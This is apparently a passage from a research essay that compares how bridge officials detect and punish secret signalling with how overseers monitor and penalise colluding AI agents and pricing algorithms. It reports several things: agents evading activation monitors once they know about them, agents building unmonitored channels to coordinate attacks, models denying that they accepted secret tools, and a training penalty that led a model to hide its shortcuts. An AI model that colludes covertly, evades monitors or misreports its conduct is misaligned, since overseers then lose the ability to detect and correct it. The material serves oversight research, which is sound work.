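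AUROC is also a poor guide to how a monitor would perform if false alarms had to be rare. On Llama, with false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusive runs in the new tasks. Suppose an overseer checks 100,000 conversations and one in 1,000 is collusive. At those rates, the monitor would catch 38 of the 100 collusive conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would identify actual collusion.

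On blackjack, one method caught every collusive game and raised no false alarms in 20 honest games. Twenty games are too few to establish a 1% false-alarm rate, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 14% of honest games would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

The colluding agents also differed from the honest ones in having been told to collude. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of these secret instructions and gave every agent the same final request, but the instructions were still in each colluder's prompt. They also trained a control classifier to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither group had secret instructions, so this control doesn't rule out that a classifier separating colluders from honest agents detects the instructions rather than the collusion.

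In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested whether detectors can distinguish agents that collude from agents that are told to collude but refuse. They created the refusers by adding a note to the same instruction, saying that the agent had decided to refuse. A classifier trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell the two groups apart (its AUROC was 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). Their rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

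The researchers then trained a better classifier, including refusers among its examples of honest agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text and ran the model over it again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the fall. In repeats with two other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Even so, most of the classifier's success seems to have come from recognising the instruction.

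The classifier also had an advantage over message monitors because the activations reflected private instructions that weren't available to the monitors. Before the committee voted, the improved classifier caught 86% of attempts at collusion with a 1% false-alarm rate, while a program given each member's public position in every round caught only 5%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued for the target option in public, so there was often nothing in the discussion to find.

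An overseer who has the agents' prompts can find an instruction to collude by reading them. The classifier is more useful when the overseer can't see where the goal came from, for instance if someone has hacked an agent or trained the goal into its weights. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by training some agents on colluders' replies, without mentioning collusion in any prompt. Their classifier separated these agents almost perfectly from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the alarm threshold they had set earlier no longer worked, because the classifier flagged 21% of the honest runs as well as every collusive one.

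To look for signs of the decision to collude, the researchers gave many agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join in. A classifier trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction, so the agents' activations do seem to contain some information about the decision. But even the best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and adding more examples didn't help.

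### Collusion that nobody asked for

Private codes that agents develop by themselves are the most worrying case, and the evidence on them is weak. Rose and colleagues tried their classifiers on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending enough information to check the work properly, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent approved it anyway. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

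Only two of those 229 cases contained an open statement of collusion in the agents' justifications and later reflections. The researchers acknowledge that the others may have involved poor judgement rather than collusion. If so, a classifier that failed to flag them wasn't necessarily wrong.

Mohsin and Rahman got a different result with recordings of the same kind of task. Their activation classifier did no better than chance, but a simple program that counted words had an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. The two teams used different recordings, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, Mohsin and Rahman's result shows that activation classifiers won't always beat a simple analysis of the messages.

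Rose and colleagues also simulated part of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on another company, Hugging Face. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted the kind of forbidden help the researchers were looking for, which is too few to tell how well a classifier would detect it.

Agents that know about a classifier can also make it less effective. With the threshold unchanged, Mohsin and Rahman's classifier caught 87% of collusion attempts by unsuspecting agents, 71% when the agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not train agents to beat the classifier, which would be a harder test.

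For now, activation classifiers are better for choosing which conversations to investigate than for proving collusion. They can flag agents whose messages look innocent, but a high score may only mean that an agent read an instruction and then refused it.

### Evidence that bridge officials never have

At the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, the European Bridge League had to prove both that the players had an arrangement and that they used it. Nobody can record what a player is thinking during an auction, so bridge officials have to infer an agreement from what the players do.

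Activation classifiers respond to a secret instruction or goal even before the agent acts on it, so they offer evidence about the arrangement between agents, while the rewording test offers evidence that the partner used a code. Together they could make a much stronger case than either alone. An agent that received an instruction but ignored it should be cleared on the basis of its actions, like a bridge player who turned down an offer to cheat.

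Copies of a model have the same weights, so one classifier can monitor the activations of all of them. A model with different weights needs its own classifier, because the same activation can mean something different in that model.

Each of these methods needs more access than the last. A message monitor needs only a record of the messages. The rewording test needs the partner's complete prompts, including the private parts that the overseer withholds from the outsider, and the ability to run the same model again. It doesn't need the weights, so it can work with a model that customers reach only over the internet. It also takes many runs. Denamganaï used 46 replies for each message tested.

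An activation classifier needs access to the internal activity of every agent it monitors. A company that runs all its agents on open-weight models has this access, as does the provider of a closed model, but the provider's customers usually don't. If a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent from another provider, neither side can inspect both. Each provider could run its own classifier and report the result to an auditor without handing over weights or confidential prompts.

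The auditor would then need a common standard, because a score of 3 from one classifier may not mean the same as a score of 3 from another. Providers could instead report how rarely an honest conversation would score as high. Mohsin and Rahman's tests suggest several other rules for anyone who wants to rely on such results:

- Include agents that receive the instruction to collude but refuse it.
- Score every attempt before its outcome is known. After a committee had voted, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 without reading anything else.
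- Test the classifier on wordings and tasks that it hasn't seen, as the unused matches did for the alleged card code.
- Report how many attempts it catches at a strict false-alarm rate, with enough honest conversations to measure that rate. Even with 3,894 of them, a rate of 0.1% allows only about four false alarms.

An overseer also needs to check the alarm threshold whenever the task changes. Mohsin and Rahman set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, but the rates were 2.5% and 4.0% when they moved their classifier between committees and code review. An overseer can correct this with honest conversations alone and doesn't need new examples of collusion.

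The rewording test needs similar rules. Someone has to decide in advance which messages to test, who rewords them, which model acts as the outsider and how to classify the actions. Otherwise, an accused developer could raise the same objections that Fantoni and Nunes's experts raised about diagonal cards and selected matches. The overseer should also decide beforehand how to respond to a positive result, since evidence that justifies a closer look at two agents may be too weak to justify shutting them down.

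## Penalties for bridge partnerships and for trained agents

A bridge authority that finds a pair guilty of secret signalling can suspend both players, forbid them to play together again and take away what they won. These penalties depend on each player having only one career to lose and being unable to come back as a copy with a new name, which may not be true of AI agents.

### What a guilty pair loses

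The usual penalty combines a suspension for each player with a much longer ban on the partnership. For instance, the European Bridge League's *EBL Disciplinary Commission 19.05.2016* (2016) announced that Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz were each suspended for five years, could never play together again and had to pay for the investigation and hearing.

The ban on the partnership targets the private code. A code is useless without a partner who knows it, so separating the players stops them from using it even if neither has reformed. The ban also does less harm than a suspension if the verdict was wrong, because both players can carry on with other partners. But either player could teach the code to someone new.

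Taking away titles is more awkward, because the biggest ones go to teams and the cheats' teammates may have known nothing. After the coughing case, the World Bridge Federation took the 2013 seniors' title and medals from the whole German team and moved the next three teams up. It also banned the two players for ten years each and for life as a pair, but the German appeal court later ruled that it couldn't impose those bans. In 1979, when Steve Sion and Alan Cokin confessed to signalling with their pencils, the American league cancelled only their own share of a team win. People still disagree about whether their teammates should have kept the title.

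Some teammates of cheating pairs give up their prizes without being ordered to. The Neapolitan Club reports that four Germans returned their silver medals and renounced their prize money from a 2014 European event in which they had played on a team with a pair that later admitted cheating.

Taking the title from the whole team is probably the better rule, though it is hard on innocent teammates. The opponents lost to the whole team, and players who could lose a medal because a teammate cheated have a reason to choose their teammates carefully.

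### Verdicts that others did not accept

The World Bridge Federation announced no penalty for Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro after its committee found them guilty in 1965. It left the punishment to the British Bridge League, whose inquiry found the case not proven.

The case of Richard Katz and Larry Cohen (not the well-known bridge author) ended without a verdict. In January 1977, officials at the trials for the North American team investigated an allegation of improper communication between them. The American league's president then announced that both had resigned from their team and from the league. This left their team with three players, so it had to forfeit.

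Newspapers quoted "reliable sources" as saying that Katz and Cohen had committed serious infractions. The pair sued for $44 million, alleging defamation and forced resignation among other things, and later filed an antitrust suit. The parties settled in February 1982, before a trial that lawyers expected to last five to eight weeks. The league readmitted both players on condition that they didn't play together, though they could apply to do so from March 1984. Its insurer paid legal costs, including $75,000 to the two players. The league's president at the time of the settlement pointed out that nobody had presented evidence on the charge, because the pair had resigned first.

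The league therefore got the separation it wanted without having to prove anything, and Katz and Cohen came back with no finding against them. The compromise was reasonable for both parties, but everyone else could go on believing what they had believed in 1977.

A penalty can also fail for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In March 2017, a court in Cologne lifted the German federation's own suspension of the two players in the coughing case. According to a newspaper account relayed by the Neapolitan Club, the court considered whether the players had accepted the federation's disciplinary rules simply by taking part in its events, and did not question the cheating allegations.

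### What a confession is worth

Sion and Cokin confessed but still received a five-year ban. Afterwards the league let both return, but not as partners. Cokin went on to promote youth bridge. Sion was involved in another serious proprieties case in 1997, and the league expelled him for life. Both men had received the same penalty for the same offence, so it's hard to attribute either man's later conduct to the penalty.

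Josef Piekarek and Alexander Smirnov confessed earlier in the process. In September 2015, after Boye Brogeland received an anonymous tip about them, they admitted "ethical violations" and offered to stop playing for two years and never to play together again. The European Bridge League suspended them immediately (*EBL Investigation Committee 2*, 2015), and Germany withdrew from the world championship. Nine months later, the league banned each of them for four years and banned them for life as a pair (*EBL Disciplinary Commission Decision 9.9.16*, 2016). The American league imposed the same penalty.

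In an extract published by the Neapolitan Club, the two players explained that they had signaled the strength of their hands by where they placed their bidding cards on the tray. They had copied the method from others and said they used it only sporadically, especially against opponents they suspected of cheating. According to the English Bridge Union (2016), they pleaded guilty to "pre-arranging the method of inappropriate communication and of practicing it". The Court of Arbitration for Sport later required the European league to prove those same two elements against Fantoni and Nunes. Because the two players had confessed, officials did not have to prove them with statistics.

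The German federation reduced its own ten-year ban on the pair because they had admitted their guilt before a full investigation, the Neapolitan Club reports. At European level, the reduction for confessing looks small. The pair got four years, while Fisher and Schwartz, who denied cheating, got five and were ordered to pay the costs. The cases differ in other ways, but suppose that a guilty pair expects four years if it confesses and five if it is convicted after a denial. Confessing then shortens the expected ban only if the chance of conviction is above 80%. A reduction of this size will mostly attract pairs that already expect to be convicted.

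Competition authorities offer much more to those who confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a cartel of truck makers in which the firm that revealed the cartel avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Full immunity for the first member to confess makes each member worry that another will do so first. Piekarek and Smirnov confessed together, so neither was trying to confess before the other.

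### When cheating pays

For a pair that cares only about its own rewards, cheating pays if

*G* > *p* × *S*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of punishment and *S* is what the punishment costs, including the loss of anything won by cheating.

Suppose that secret signals would earn a professional pair an extra $60,000 a year and that a ban would cost them $500,000. (All these figures are invented.) Cheating then pays unless the yearly chance of punishment is above 60/500, or 12%. That may sound easy to reach, but several things have to happen before a guilty pair is punished:

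| Step | Chance, if the previous step has happened |
|---|---|
| Officials notice the signals | 40% |
| They bring a charge | 50% |
| The tribunal convicts | 60% |
| The penalty survives appeals and lawsuits | 75% |

Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $45,000, so the pair gains $15,000 on average by cheating. The threat of a lawsuit affects the second step as well as the last, because an organisation that can't afford a long trial may not bring a charge. If officials charged 80% of the pairs they noticed, the chance of punishment would be 14.4% and the expected penalty $72,000, so the pair would lose $12,000 on average.

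Longer bans raise *S*, but they may also lower *p*, because sports tribunals want stronger proof of more serious charges. If doubling the cost of a ban made tribunals convict half as often, the expected penalty would still be $45,000. Barriers such as screens reduce *G* instead, because a pair forced to use a cruder signal gains less from it.

Relaxing the standard of proof raises *p*, but it also means punishing more honest pairs, which is unfair and weakens deterrence. If honest players face a chance *f* of wrongful punishment, only the extra risk from cheating, *p* − *f*, deters them, so cheating is worthwhile if *G* > (*p* − *f*) × *S*.

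This correction can reverse the effect of a penalty. In Denamganaï's simulated market, the monitor that read all the sellers' messages flagged nine of ten markets without collusion and six of ten in which a pair used only a private code. If an operator had fined sellers whenever that monitor flagged their market, *p* − *f* would have been −0.3, and sellers could have reduced their fines by adopting the code.

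### What a penalty means for a trained agent

A ban on a bridge player does several things at once. It keeps the player away from the table, costs them money and warns others. For an AI agent, an overseer has to arrange each of these effects separately:

| Penalty | What it changes | Closest equivalent in bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reward in training | The agent's weights | A player who learns from being punished |
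| Loss of tools or channels | What the agent can do | Screens, or a suspension |
| Replacement of the partner | Whom the agent works with | A ban on the partnership |
| Liability for the deployer | The incentives of the company running the agent | A team that loses its title |

Idowu and colleagues also describe milder forms of exclusion. A platform could keep a suspect agent running but away from valuable transactions, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it permanently.

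Removing a tool works whether or not the agent cares about the penalty, because the agent can't use a channel that no longer exists. A threatened fine works only if something in the agent's training or instructions leads it to act on the threat, such as a prompt that tells it to maximise profit. A fine that the agent never sees can influence only the agent's owner.

It is also hard to decide whom to punish, which Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but they can rarely tell which weights or training episodes produced an agent's collusive behaviour, or whether the agent was coordinating at all rather than finding a profitable pattern by chance. The problem is simpler in bridge because a prearranged code needs two people, and officials can normally punish both.

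Copying and renaming are worse problems. A developer could respond to a ban on "Model A" by changing 1% of its parameters and releasing "Model A.1" with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question when a modified agent becomes a new one. Copying also makes it hard to decide what to ban. If an overseer bans a set of weights because two agents colluded, the ban may shut down thousands of copies doing honest work. Banning only the two agents achieves little if their owner can start two more from the same weights.

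Making the deployer liable avoids much of this, because a company remains the same when it renames its agent. It also penalises the party that can keep logs, test agents before release and choose different ones. Idowu and colleagues warn that this could unfairly punish organisations for behaviour they didn't program. That is a serious objection to large fines for collusion nobody could have foreseen, but a much weaker one if the deployer ignored an alarm or kept no records. Similarly, a bridge player deserves less sympathy for losing a medal if they knew what their teammates were doing.

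Leniency could help with attribution if agents reported one another. Under the scheme Idowu and colleagues describe, the first agent to hand over evidence would escape punishment, and later reports would earn less. But an agent may not know that its learned behaviour counts as collusion, and it may file false reports against competitors. Agents could also take turns to collude and confess if the reward were generous enough. Two copies of one model may not compete to report first, since they will probably make the same choice.

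### Written bans and enforced fines

The easiest penalty to apply is a rule in the prompt that forbids collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a rule with enforced fines in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. A product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product.

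The researchers graded collusion partly by how far each product's market was concentrated in one firm. They measured this by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. An even split scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a 95–5 split scores 0.905, which is 81% higher. A score more than 80% above the competitive level counted as severe collusion, as did extreme specialisation by either firm.

They ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using three models and the three possible mixed pairs. The first arrangement had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public results for signs of collusion and gave offenders a warning, then fines, then a suspension.

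| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforced penalties lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models.

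The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially the same condition for deterrence as the one above, in which the chance of a sanction times its cost must at least equal the gain from collusion. Suppose a firm makes $700 a round by competing and $900 by dividing the market. The 35% fine costs $315, so it deters the firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 200/315, or about 63%. The 100% fine costs $900, so a 22% chance is enough.

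The penalties mostly corrected firms after they had started to collude. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also sent each firm regular notices about its status and how to recover it. The written ban did not include these notices, so some of the improvement may have come from them and not from the fines.

The program also looked for the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The firms clearly produced fewer of those patterns when fined, but they might have found another way to keep prices up. Their profits fell, which is encouraging, although the fines may account for some of the drop.

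### Offering agents a secret advantage

Words alone had a much larger effect in another experiment. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a secret advantage in two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and the other about harvesting apples while keeping a shared river clean. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints for both of them. They told each model that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. The model and its chosen partner could each refuse without penalty.

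Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The researchers then changed the wording of the offer. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel in some of the models:

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical warning | Warning and threatened penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
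| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

After an explicit ethical warning, the larger models almost never accepted the offer. Smaller models responded more to the threat of disqualification or lost points, but still often accepted. The threat didn't always help. Mixtral-8×7B refused the strategic hints every time after the ethical warning, but accepted them 52% of the time when the offer also mentioned penalties.

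The two models that refused the openly unfair offer accepted the same tool when nobody called it unfair, as did four newer models. This makes the refusals less reassuring, because someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to warn them that a tool is unfair. Some of the newer models also denied having accepted a tool when only their public report was visible, which is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on agents to confess.

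In the bluffing game, where players could challenge one another's claims, partners who accepted a private channel often agreed not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. But GPT-4.1 mostly failed to form an alliance, because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every time.

A written rule probably works better when the agent can recognise when it applies, which may explain why the warning worked here but the written ban failed in the market. Zeng and Rudzicz asked each model one clear question, next to a statement that saying yes raised ethical concerns. The firms in the market chose quantities over many rounds, and no single choice looked like a decision to collude. The comparison is rough because the models differed.

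### Punishing agents that already collude

Removing the reward for collusion may not stop two agents that are already in the habit of colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's work on computer code. A rule let an agent approve its partner's work only after receiving the partner's complete test log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so the rule required them to reject everything. However, they earned 10 points for each verdict that was right about the work itself, so approving usually earned more points.

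Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents approved anyway. This is a mild form of collusion, and since nobody could have met the rule's conditions for approval, it may seem a sensible response to a bad rule. What makes the experiment useful is what came next. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair had colluded twice, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents approved in the rounds that followed:

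| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and agents told so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

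Two of the three models behaved almost the same after the reward stopped. The penalty had little effect unless a message named the violation, and even then it had a large effect on only one model. But the penalty for an improper approval was only 10 points. A correct approval earned 10, so an agent that improperly approved good work broke even, as it would have by rejecting the work. A larger penalty might have worked better.

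Replacing one partner is the closest test of bridge's ban on a partnership. When there was no reward, this stopped joint approval, but only because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to approve as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five rounds in half the runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

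If a bridge pair is separated but the players aren't suspended, one experienced partner can bring the habit of colluding to the next partnership, and does so more easily if collusion is still rewarded. Unlike bridge officials, an overseer of AI agents can erase both partners' memories. Doing so ended the collusion completely, but erasing only part of the memory usually didn't. Cahyono removed the past messages, the agents' private reflections and the reasons given for past verdicts, one at a time, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part.

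A memory wipe can't remove a habit that training has put in the weights.

Repairing the rule worked best. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through and agents no longer had to break the rule to do their job. Agents that had colluded then approved the faulty work Cahyono gave them to check in only 2 of 135 cases. Overseers who find agents ignoring a safeguard should therefore check whether the agents could have complied with it. This won't help against agents that collude because it is profitable, since there may be no faulty rule to repair.

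### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty during training changes an agent more deeply than a fine or a new partner does, so it is the most attractive option and also the riskiest. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores best, and an agent can avoid a penalty for collusion either by not colluding or by colluding in a way that the monitor misses.

Suppose that collusion earns 5 points, the penalty is 10 points, and the monitor catches open collusion far more often than collusion by private code:

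| Behaviour | Gain | Chance of a penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 0 | 1% | −0.1 |
| Open collusion | 5 | 80% | −3 |
| Collusion by private code | 5 | 10% | 4 |

The penalty makes open collusion unprofitable, but colluding through the code now scores best. Agents may never learn the code, because they have to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. If they do learn it, the penalty will have replaced collusion that the monitor could detect with collusion that it mostly misses. For honesty to score best, the penalty would have to exceed 5/(0.10 − 0.01), or about 56 points. Honest agents would then lose more than half a point on average to false alarms.

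*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a case in which a penalty changed what a model revealed. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the open discussions would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

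This episode shows that a penalty can make a monitor's readings improve faster than the behaviour it monitors. A monitor that reads agents' messages to each other could have the same problem. But the episode involved only one model's reasoning about its own work, so it doesn't show that penalties make agents invent private codes. Google gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

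Overseers can apply the same policy to collusion by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the result. They also have to avoid repeatedly retraining the agents until that monitor stops raising alarms, because this would select for agents that it can't catch.

Another option is to penalise the outcome of collusion instead of the messages. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Agents can't evade a penalty on prices by rewording their messages. But sellers who raised their prices by exactly the same amount would all be charging the average, so a well-coordinated group could still avoid the penalty.

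## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without exchanging messages

Two sellers can keep prices high without exchanging any messages if each can see the other's prices and expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own. A monitor that reads everything the sellers write will find no evidence of this coordination, and the rewording test can't be used because there are no messages to reword.

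### When a price cut doesn't pay

Several of the experiments below use the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products to 100 potential customers, and each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm charges the most profitable price given the other's price, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

Suppose, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, do in their model, that sellers can choose only a high price or the competitive one. Seller A's profit per period is then:

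| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 1.92 | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| A charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

In any single period, A earns more at the low price whatever B does. But suppose B charges 1.92 until A cuts its price, and 1.47 for ever after. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what 1 of profit next period is worth to A now. Holding the high price is worth 33.8/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cutting it is worth 36.8 + 22.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding is at least as good if

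*δ* ≥ (36.8 − 33.8) / (36.8 − 22.3) ≈ 0.21.

If A can choose any price, its most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns 41.2 for one period and raises the threshold discount factor to 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.95, a common choice in simulations, holding the high price is worth 676 and making that cut is worth 465.

The threshold also depends on how fast B reacts. If B took ten periods to respond, A would earn 41.2 in each of them, and the threshold would rise to 0.91 (the tenth root of 0.39). Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes therefore makes high prices easier to sustain, even if it follows a simple fixed rule and does not learn.

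### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs could reach high prices without anyone giving them such a rule. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of what it expects to earn from each price in each situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the experiment. The sellers had 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the period before, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every period, a seller updated the entry it had just used:

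new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation).

The last term lets a seller learn how its rival reacts. A price cut might earn 41 now but lead to a situation where the rival also charges little and every entry in the table has a low value. The value of cutting then falls, and the seller cuts its price less often. Sellers try many random prices at first and gradually stop experimenting.

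Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms, and prices settled on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other nearly always cut its price too, and both then returned to their old prices. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier and interpreted it as reward and punishment.

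Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations. According to the summary of their results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had just been better at forecasting demand, we would expect a lone adopter to gain too. This suggests that the two programs' reactions to each other mattered, though we can't tell from it what either had learned.

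### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the enormous number of trials that a Q-learning seller needs to learn from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself written plans for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that its competitor was a program.

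The researchers compared two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. A regulator would have found little to object to in either prompt, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second version. The first produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's.

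In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and profits were about 43% of the way. The tendency to price above the competitive level had persisted through more than two years of progress in language models.

### What keeps the prices high

Plans to avoid price wars partly explain the agents' high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average than in the original runs. Replacing the plans with sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by 0.038.

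It is less clear that a price cut would have drawn much punishment. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, an agent whose rival cut its price by 0.10 lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period. The agents also changed their prices slowly, so the effect of a lasting cut would build up. But if we take the estimates at face value, a permanent cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would eventually lower the rival's price by only about 0.05, and the seller that made the cut would earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The agents might react more sharply to a large cut than these averages suggest, but the measured punishment looks too weak to deter such a cut.

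Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answered this question exactly for their Q-learning sellers by freezing one seller's table and calculating the best possible response to it. A one-period price cut followed by a return to the learned strategy lowered the seller's profit in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best response, which could include repeated cuts, raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs that the researchers trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment.

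Two other tests count against the punishment theory. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, its rival usually responded with a price cut, just as it did when undercut. They also matched the sellers with a program that would charge a high price until undercut and then punish for ever. Within four periods, 77% of sellers had undercut it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because sellers stop experimenting before they find the profitable price cuts.

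What each seller learned works only with the partner it trained with. When the researchers paired sellers from separate training runs and stopped them from learning further, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. The performance of self-play agents in Hanabi collapses in the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the high price a convention that the pair keeps, although here neither seller tells the other anything.

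### Whether the results carry over to real markets

The Q-learning sellers trained for 2 million periods, which would take 228 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Real sellers also have far more than 15 prices to choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 200 prices with the same amount of training, the sellers got only 23% of the way to monopoly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that sellers using neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learners in some runs, but left open whether this kind of trial and error resembles how real sellers learn.

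Most other learning algorithms compete if customers care only about price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. They paired each of seven standard algorithms with itself and with each of the others. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices, but two copies of UCB kept their prices near the highest allowed.

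Language models need no such training, but Bichler and colleagues found that the models' prices depended on how the seller deployed them. Agents that saw the full price history and set one price every period could keep prices high when playing against each other. Prices moved towards competitive levels when the agents saw only a summary and chose probabilities for different prices once every 25 periods.

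The sellers in most experiments are also identical, which real competitors rarely are. Keppo and colleagues varied this with agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
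| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices further than two did, although they took longer. Having four or five sellers lowered prices.

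Given these results, autonomous collusion is unlikely in a market with many sellers who use different software. It is more likely if two or three sellers rent similar models and give them similar goals, which could easily happen. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have already adopted generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues point out that such systems are too new to have produced large-scale public data, so nobody can yet say whether they raise prices in practice.

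### Agreement and parallel conduct

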